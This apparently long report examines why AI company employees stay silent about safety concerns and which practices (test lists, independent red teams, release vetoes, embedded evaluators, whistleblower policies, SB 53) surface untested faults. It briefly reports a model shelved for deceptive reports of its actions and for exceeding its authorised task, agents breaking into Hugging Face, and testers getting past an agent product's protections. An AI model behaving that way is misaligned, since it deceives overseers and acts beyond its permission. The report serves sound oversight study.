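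The interviews were part of an argument for government action, and Gladstone chose which remarks to publish. They show that some employees at leading laboratories felt this way in early 2024. The total of 200 includes experts from outside the companies, so it is not a count of worried employees.

### Employees who speak in public

Many AI company staff have also openly criticised the direction of their industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of the leading companies, warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter appeared on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures and had 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

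The number of people who signed this letter suggests that fear does not silence most workers at these companies, but signing it carried unusually little risk. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. An OpenAI researcher who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

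The letter's wording also made it easy for people with quite different opinions to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* pointed out that it asked for preparations, not a slowdown, and did not spell out the worst dangers. Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signatories quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis.

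Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. By comparison, six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which criticised AI companies directly, withheld their names (The Hill). Thirteen is a very small sample, and people have other reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding online harassment. Still, the difference is consistent with people being more afraid to criticise an employer than to agree with one.

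Signing a letter is also safer when more people sign it. If a company were willing to punish five critics and picked them at random, each of ten signatories would face a 50% risk, but each of 250 would face a 2% risk. The tester in the earlier example would speak up only if the chance of a penalty were below 2%. A letter with several hundred signatures from her company could achieve that, but a bug report cannot because it usually has one author.

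A letter about military AI is better evidence that staff will contradict their employers. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, hundreds of employees at the two companies called for limits on military uses of AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. One of the letter's stated purposes was "to create shared understanding and solidarity". People who do not know whether their colleagues agree with them may all keep quiet about the same worry.

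Other employees have given warnings on camera. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, describes several of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also at DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

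It is remarkable that people can say such things about their employer's main product and keep their jobs, but Nanda's estimate is not unusual in the field. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was also 10%. A DeepMind employee who announces that the company skipped a particular test last month accuses identifiable colleagues, whereas one who gives the 10% figure repeats a common opinion about the future of a whole industry.

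Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something to say, and safety staff were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 at the time of the Czech report. The videos and letters cannot measure silence because silent employees do not appear in them. Readers cannot tell from the 1,324 signatures how many other people wanted to sign but were afraid, how many disagreed, and how many never saw the letter.

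### Why volunteers give a distorted picture

Surveys can also misstate how common silence is. The employees most afraid of speaking up at work may be afraid to answer questions about it, which makes silence look rarer than it is. But people with a grievance may be eager to respond, and that makes silence look more common. It is impossible to correct a survey without knowing which effect is stronger.

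The following table shows two invented companies with 1,000 employees each. At both, 300 people have kept quiet about a safety concern.

| Employees | Share who answer the survey | Number at company A | Answers at A | Number at company B | Answers at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet and still frightened | 5% | 200 | 10 | 280 | 14 |
| Kept quiet and now angry | 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Never kept quiet | 10% | 700 | 70 | 700 | 70 |

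The true rate of silence is 30% at both companies, but the surveyed rate is 42% at company A (50 of 120 answers) and 24% at company B (22 of 92). Company B looks healthier, although more of its employees are still afraid.

A low response rate can make this kind of error large. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied to its survey. If a tenth of a company's staff answered a survey about silence and 40% of those respondents had kept quiet, the true rate for the whole company could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. The extremes are very unlikely, but the answers alone can't rule them out.

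Researchers can reduce one part of the problem with a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No "yes" is incriminating, because the coin may have produced it. If 65% of a large group answer "yes", about 50 percentage points of that come from the coin, and the other 15 come from the half who told the truth, so the real rate is about 30%. The method does not help with people who never open the survey.

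Repeating the same survey would also help. If the same kinds of people respond each year, the bias stays roughly constant, so a sharp rise in reported silence after a dismissal would be evidence of a real increase, even if the level in any one year is unreliable. But an unusually frightening dismissal could change who responds, and the reported rate might then fall while fear was spreading.

### From silence to an untested failure

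Even an exact measure of how often workers stay silent would not show how many faulty products result. Most unspoken concerns are not about a missing test, and in many of the other cases a colleague reports the problem or a manager would have ignored it. At a hypothetical company, employees keep quiet about 1,000 concerns in a year. One in ten is about a specific product fault. In half of those cases nobody else mentions the fault, and in a fifth of that half a report would have changed the release. Silence due to fear or a sense of futility would therefore lead to ten failures a year (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2).

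Ten is only 1% of the silences, but those ten could include the company's worst failure of the year. The intermediate percentages matter as much as the first number, and none of these surveys or interview studies estimates them. Movchan Agency's survey counts people who kept quiet in meetings. Ali and colleagues and Widder and colleagues describe what makes it hard to act on a concern. Vuori and Huy trace the effect of silence as far as executives' decisions, but those decisions were about a company's technology in general, not a skipped test.

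Researchers could measure silence more accurately by starting from faults instead of people. They could take 50 faults that reached users, half of them on sensitive subjects, and match the two halves for severity and how easy the faults were to find. They would then ask everyone who used each product before its release what they noticed, and compare the answers with bug reports and messages from the time. If testers saw the sensitive faults as often as the ordinary ones but reported them less, self-censorship would be a likely cause. Edmondson's hospital study had a similar strength, since the investigators did not rely only on what staff chose to report.

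Such a study would require a company to open its records. Meta's experience gives a company's lawyers a reason to refuse, because the findings could help people who sue. Lawsuits may eventually make some of the same records available without the company's consent. These records would come from companies whose products had already done enough harm to end up in court, so they would not show what is typical.

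## Company practices that lead people to look for failures

A company can close testing gaps by requiring the tests that people are reluctant to propose, paying someone to run them, and deciding in advance what will happen if the product fails. It can do this without first measuring how many employees keep quiet. Hardly any research measures how such practices affect product testing, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, hospitals, airlines, and decisions at a few companies.

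### Required lists of sensitive tests

A required test list names the tests that every product of a certain kind must undergo before release. For the face-recognition lock in the earlier example, the list would include measuring the failure rate by skin tone. The tester then does not have to suggest that this lock might work badly on dark skin, because the company requires the same test for every such lock.

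A list of tests mainly counters fear at the first step, when a team chooses what to test. It also helps a team that would never have thought of a particular test, and it makes rushed work easier to spot, since a hurried team has to leave a line blank for any test it skips.

Hospitals have tried something similar with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which requires operating teams to confirm aloud the patient's identity, the site of the operation and other basics. When eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it in 2007 and 2008, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists a few years later, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and their staff may also have ticked the boxes without confirming the items aloud.

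Software teams can also treat testing as a formality, for instance by choosing a test so easy that the product is sure to pass. A useful entry for the lock specifies how many people to test, in what light, and what failure rate is too high.

Lists also lag behind products. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks had exposed kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Somebody had to notice and report the failures before they could become tests, so a list works only if people can add to it safely. An employee who has to propose a new entry about race to the product team in person faces the same risk as before. A group outside the product team could own the list and accept anonymous suggestions.

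### Red teams that do not answer to the product's managers

Members of a red team succeed when they make a product fail, so they have less reason to fear running an awkward test and recording the result. How much this helps depends on who decides their pay. If they work for the product's manager, who gets promoted for launching it, every serious finding embarrasses the person who writes their performance review.

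After a US government board criticised Microsoft's security in 2024, the company's threat intelligence team, which tracks hackers, began reporting directly to the chief information security officer, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Will Hold Executives Accountable for Cybersecurity*. Each product team also got a deputy security chief. A deputy inside a product team hears about plans early but may come under pressure to meet the team's deadlines.

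A cheaper alternative is to ask someone at the release meeting to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared people in that role with people who sincerely disagree. In an experiment she described in Spirituality & Health (2018), each participant and three other people discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The researchers had scripted the other three people's arguments. Two of them agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both versions used the same arguments. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

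Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to reject it. They counted and graded participants' solutions, and the sincere dissenter led to better results than any of the three. They also noted that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

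Even the devil's advocate who believed the position did worse, so being asked to disagree seems to weaken its effect. Nemeth suggested in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single dissenter, even one who is wrong, frees others to disagree with a unanimous majority.

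Assigned criticism may be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which people argue for opposing plans. The devil's advocate groups based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. The experiment compared only these two methods, so it cannot show how either compares with sincere dissent or with no dissent.

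The participants in these experiments were not risking their careers. Also, unlike a devil's advocate, a red team can show managers a defect, such as a lock that does not open. The defect is there whether or not the tester is sincere. Nemeth's results matter more when the evidence is ambiguous and somebody has to argue for a delay, as when OpenAI's testers felt that the 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off. In that situation, the company should hear from the tester who is worried rather than from a colleague assigned to object.

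### Authority to stop a release

A red team can find a serious fault and watch the company release the product anyway. To prevent this, a company can let a person or committee outside the product team refuse approval, or it can write down beforehand which test results rule out a release. Both methods also give testers more reason to report faults, because somebody who hears about a fault can act on it.

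OpenAI used such a standard in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it also tried to use external tools when this could create safety risks.

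The model was better than its predecessor in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was always a trade-off in safety and alignment, and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

OpenAI shelved the model despite commercial reasons to release it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company's annual developer conference was about to begin and that Anthropic released a competing model the same day. This makes it more likely that the test results influenced the decision. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the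 company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the model over the same results if it had been under less scrutiny.

Even so, this is the clearest example among these cases of the whole process working. Employees tested whether a flagship product deceived its users, recorded that it did so more than the previous model, and told people who then cancelled the launch. Outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff could have stopped the launch alone or had to persuade Sam Altman, the chief executive. The difference would matter at the next launch, particularly if Altman disagreed with them.

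A written threshold may also change the conditions of a release without preventing it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections.

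That is a sensible way to use a threshold if the protections work. But people may disagree about whether the protections are good enough, and they may be under pressure to launch. A company therefore needs to settle who makes that judgment as well as what the threshold is. In 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that it had put all its safety governance under one committee, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh opinions, but a leader who will soon return to another job in the company may hesitate to block a future boss's launch.

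### Pay and promotion that reward findings

Pay can offset fear as well as the incentive to skip tests for an earlier launch. In the example at the start of this report, the tester stayed silent because speaking up had an expected benefit of 1 point and an expected loss of 2.5. If the company gives her a bonus worth 2 points for any well-documented fault, the benefit rises to 3 and she speaks up. A bonus worth 3 points would be enough even if she were sure that managers would ignore her report. This works only if the bonus is for the finding itself. If she gets it only once the fault is fixed, she receives nothing when a manager ignores her report.

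Microsoft's reforms are the best-known recent attempt to use pay in this way. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, studied the attack and found a series of "avoidable errors", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance*. In its March 2024 report, the board also called the company's security culture inadequate.

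In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would put security above all other features and base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards security plans and milestones. According to ITPro, Brad Smith, the company's president, later told Congress that one-third of the individual performance part of an executive's bonus would depend on a review of that person's security work. The board's compensation committee would carry out the review and consider an independent third party's opinion.

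Microsoft also made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, alongside diversity and inclusion and, for managers, management expectations. GeekWire noted that the company did not say how much this would affect pay. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security academy. This shows effort, but employees can attend a course without reporting more flaws.

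Microsoft's scheme rewards executives for carrying out security plans, which is different from rewarding employees for finding faults. If a plan omits a fault, an executive can meet every milestone and have no reason to look for it. An outside review of the executives' work may help if the reviewer asks what the plan leaves out.

A bonus for each bug encourages testers to report trivial ones or to split one fault into five. Judging managers by the number of faults in their product is worse, because it encourages them to keep the number down by not looking or by persuading testers not to record what they find. In a hypothetical scheme, a manager loses 1 point for every fault that testers record before release and 3 points for every fault that users discover later. If users discover half of the unrecorded faults, a manager who hides one loses 1.5 points on average, so recording it is the better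 choice. If users discover only a quarter, the average loss is 0.75 points, and the manager does better by hiding it. The company can remove this incentive by deducting no points for faults found before release.

### Incident reviews that do not blame individuals

After a failure, a company can ask the people involved to write down what happened, what they knew at the time and why their decisions seemed reasonable. The company then lists changes to tests or procedures and assigns each to someone, without blaming anyone for the failure. Software companies, including Google, call this a blameless postmortem and often use it after website outages. It can lead a company to require a test that was missing, and it shows employees that they can admit a mistake without losing their standing.

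Aviation has the most developed version of this idea. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. The system has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove the names, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add the reports to a public database.

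People who report also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author. If it learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. In the tester's calculation, such a system would lower the expected penalty for speaking up and raise the one for staying silent.

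The reports have limits as evidence. Because they are voluntary, a rise in their number may mean only that people have become more willing to report, as with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital study. NASA does not verify most of them. It also can't order anyone to make a change, so the system does much more to reduce the fear of reporting than to keep warnings from being overruled. Pilots had used it to report close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington before a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

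A technology company could copy parts of the system, but employees would have less reason to trust the company's version. NASA has no say over a pilot's career, while an internal safety office works for the same executives as the person reporting. Anonymity is also difficult on a small team. If only three people tested the lock on dark skin, removing the name from a report does little to hide who wrote it.

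A manager's behaviour between incidents may matter as much as the form of the review. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a global healthcare company that tested whether managers can increase their teams' psychological safety. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence about cause than Edmondson's survey of the furniture maker. One version of the paper puts the trial's size at more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, while another uses data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees.

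MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* describes three groups of managers. Two groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each member of their team. Managers in one of these groups invited employees to talk about what was important to them and where they needed support, while meetings in the other focused on getting tasks done. The third group served as a comparison.

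The meetings about employees' own needs increased psychological safety, while the meetings about tasks increased it only in teams where it was already moderate. One possible reason is that very frightened people will not name an obstacle when their manager asks, especially if the obstacle is the manager. If so, a weekly meeting about testing progress is unlikely to reveal a fault that people are afraid to mention.

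The intervention also raised employees' ratings of their leaders and of how innovative their teams were. It worked particularly well for junior managers and majority-male teams. Castro and colleagues had registered the trial in October 2021, in *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams*, and had named the two mechanisms they wanted to compare, belonging to the team and obstacles to its work. This makes it less likely that they chose the comparison to suit the results. But people who feel safe do not necessarily report faults, and the trial did not test whether employees discovered more problems with the company's products.

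Blameless reviews can also protect an executive who overruled a clear warning, because a review that treats everything as a fault in the process may hide who made the decision. A company can forgive an engineer's honest mistake and still record that a vice-president read a warning and approved the launch. Lawyers may object to writing any of this down, for the same reason Meta's lawyers were said to prefer vague research reports.

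### Outside evaluators with direct access

An outside evaluator does not depend on the company for a promotion, so they take less personal risk by running awkward tests. If evaluators can publish what they find, it is also harder for the company to overrule them quietly. They may also look where employees haven't. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but kept investigating and eventually got past the product's protections in about half of their attempts.

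For years, evaluators worked mostly from outside and published only with permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. The company said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR presumably had little trouble getting approval, since the report was published, but a company's communications staff have reasons other than confidentiality to dislike a finding.

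In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about those models, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

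| Agreement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model designs are off limits. | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. |
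| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Six people spend four months on selected models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality. | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | For six weeks, staff approved by OpenAI study a handful of models and selected alignment tests. They can ask for more. | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

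NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships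 over time.

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo's terms allow it to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company against rumours, but it also means that OpenAI may learn what the employee said, which matters to people who fear for their careers. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

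Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the new agreement. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward result because Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. METR published that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

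Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument is reasonable in this case, but outsiders cannot judge whether he applied it too widely without seeing the redacted passages.

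Redactions do less harm if the people who approve releases can read the full report. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A fault described in that report would no longer be a testing gap, though the public might never hear of it.

Evaluators can also have career worries. Companies choose who evaluates them, and an organisation that depends on their invitations may soften a report to be invited back. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which helps, but it still hopes to return for a longer assessment in 2027. When access lasts only weeks, a company can also launch a product soon after the evaluators leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded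 Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

### A test plan for an image generator

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to generate images of people. A safety group that does not report to the product's managers keeps a written list of sensitive requests, and every image product must be tested on them. One test checks that the generator draws a variety of people when the request doesn't specify a race. Another checks for the opposite error, variety where it would be historically inaccurate, which Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Because both tests are already on the list, no engineer has to propose them.

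The company sets the pass mark before anyone runs a test. A row passes if at most one of 475 requests fails. A generator that fails 1% of the time would pass a row about 5% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would pass about 92% of the time. The red team, which belongs to the safety group, makes the requests and counts the failures.

| Request | Correct result | Failures in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
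|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in a named historical setting | Someone who fits the setting | 152 | 1 | 1 |
| A person in an ordinary job, no race stated | A varied set of four pictures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A person of a stated race | A person of that race | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| A child in an everyday scene | A harmless picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A real politician committing a crime | A refusal | 9 | 11 | 8 |

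After the first run, the engineers add an exception for historical settings. The red team repeats every row, including those that passed, and finds that the generator now refuses many requests for white people. It would have missed this if it had repeated only the rows that failed. The engineers correct the exception, and the third run passes except for the politicians.

The tester who found the refusals gets credit in her performance review. The product's manager is not penalized, because faults found before release do not count against anyone.

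An outside evaluator then writes 50 requests that the engineers have never seen, in case the engineers have tuned the generator to the list. If 5% of such requests failed, a set of 50 would include at least one failure about 92% of the time. The evaluator finds four failures, all in historical requests written in languages other than English. Its report goes to the product team and, in full, to Maria, the release officer, who can refuse the launch.

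One tester also objects to pictures of children. The row passed, but its requests were innocent, and the tester thinks that a determined user could get round the filter. Maria asks her to present the objection herself at the release meeting. Afterwards Maria records the decision:

- The company may release the generator on 3 June, for requests in English only.
- The generator must refuse every request for a real person. The red team will repeat the politician row before launch to check this.
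- The generator must not draw children until the red team has tried to get round the filter and reported the results.
- The vice-president for products wanted to include children at launch and disagrees with this decision.
- Only the chief executive can overrule it, in writing, with a copy to the board.

Three weeks after the launch, a user asks for the crew of an eighteenth-century warship and gets a picture in which half the officers are women. The incident review finds that the testers had judged historical pictures only by race, because the list defined "fits the setting" only in those terms. Nobody loses a bonus over the mistake. The safety group adds sex, age and clothing to the definition, and the red team repeats that test the same afternoon.

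## Protection for employees who report safety problems

Employees who find a dangerous fault at an AI company can often report it anonymously, and some laws forbid the company to punish them for doing so, but employees who only want to look for a fault have much less protection. Suppose Nadia tests a chatbot for a large AI company in California. She wants to check whether it gives supporters of one political party less accurate information about how to vote. She has no evidence that it does, and she expects some colleagues to take a proposal to test for this as an attack on their politics.

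### What a reporting policy must specify

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will treat them afterwards. A frightened employee is likely to assume the worst about anything the policy leaves out, so it needs to answer six questions:

- *Whom does it protect?* Contractors may see the same faults as permanent staff, and some people speak only after they leave.
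- *What may they report?* If only lawbreaking counts, nobody can safely report a release that is dangerous but legal.
- *Who receives the report?* The employee needs a way around her manager, who may be the problem.
- *How does anonymity work?* Investigators must be able to ask her questions without learning her name.
- *Who investigates?* A company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest, which may not be hers.
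- *What happens after retaliation?* She will want to know whether the company would discipline the person responsible and restore her job or pay.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic first published a policy in December 2025 and had revised it by March 2026. The Anthropic policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. A separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and other company rules.

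The table draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services. It names former employees only in an appendix for the EU. | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers |
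| What may they report? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports? | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer. The 2026 revision added other channels. |
| How does anonymity work? | The hotline lets Compliance exchange messages with an anonymous employee. | An outside firm's reporting tool does the same. |
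| Who investigates? | Compliance, Security or employee relations staff investigate misconduct. Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns. | Anthropic says its investigators can act without management's approval and include AI experts. |
| When does the employee hear back? | Within two working days, with an update within 30 days | No published deadline |
| What happens after retaliation? | Discipline, up to dismissal. Compliance may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after some cases close. | Discipline for the person responsible |

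The Future of Life Institute scored the policies on 29 points and gave Anthropic 5.7 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. The difference means little, because OpenAI got no credit for anonymous two-way messages even though its policy describes them, and full marks there would raise its total to about 5.6. Both companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work.

OpenAI's policy would help Nadia more, because its examples of safety concerns include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". If she worked there, she could report the missing test before finding any fault. She would have to show only a reasonable belief that the concern needed more attention.

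OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, which Nadia is afraid to do. She could use the hotline instead, but OpenAI does not treat the review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that leaving out the test was a legitimate business decision.

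At Anthropic, leaving out a test of voting information would probably not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with much larger dangers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an employee's proposal for such a test would fit there. The anonymous channel described on the same page is for reporting breaches of the scaling policy.

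AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations about the old one. It called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. But the policy doesn't state a right of appeal for employees who disagree with an outcome, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. AIWI also doubted that a court would enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate where the law doesn't already prohibit retaliation.

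### Google, Meta and xAI

For other companies, outsiders depend mostly on what the companies say about themselves. In a late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google made the most detailed promises. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees may go to senior leaders or regulators if it misses a deadline. Google reported no changes in 2026, but it publishes only a general code of conduct, so outsiders cannot compare these promises with the full policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

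xAI told the institute that its policy covered breaches of the law but did not select safety concerns, and that it set no deadlines. It also did not name any specific form of retaliation that the policy prohibits. Nadia could not use such a policy unless leaving out her test was illegal.

Meta keeps its full policy internal. In 2026 it said it was developing a way to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Meta scored 4.7, but the institute thought the company's conduct undermined the policy. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An employee deciding whether to trust Meta may give this enforcement more weight than the policy.

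### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which require enormous amounts of computing power. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

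The law protects "covered employees" from retaliation. According to the text on FindLaw, these are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by a model that its developer can no longer control. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, a similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

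A covered employee may tell the authorities that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

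Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for the same two kinds of report, and must send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets an employee who sues successfully recover attorney's fees. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not promise monthly updates, though the company may provide them anyway. The policy seems to open the anonymous hotline to all staff, which is more than the law requires.

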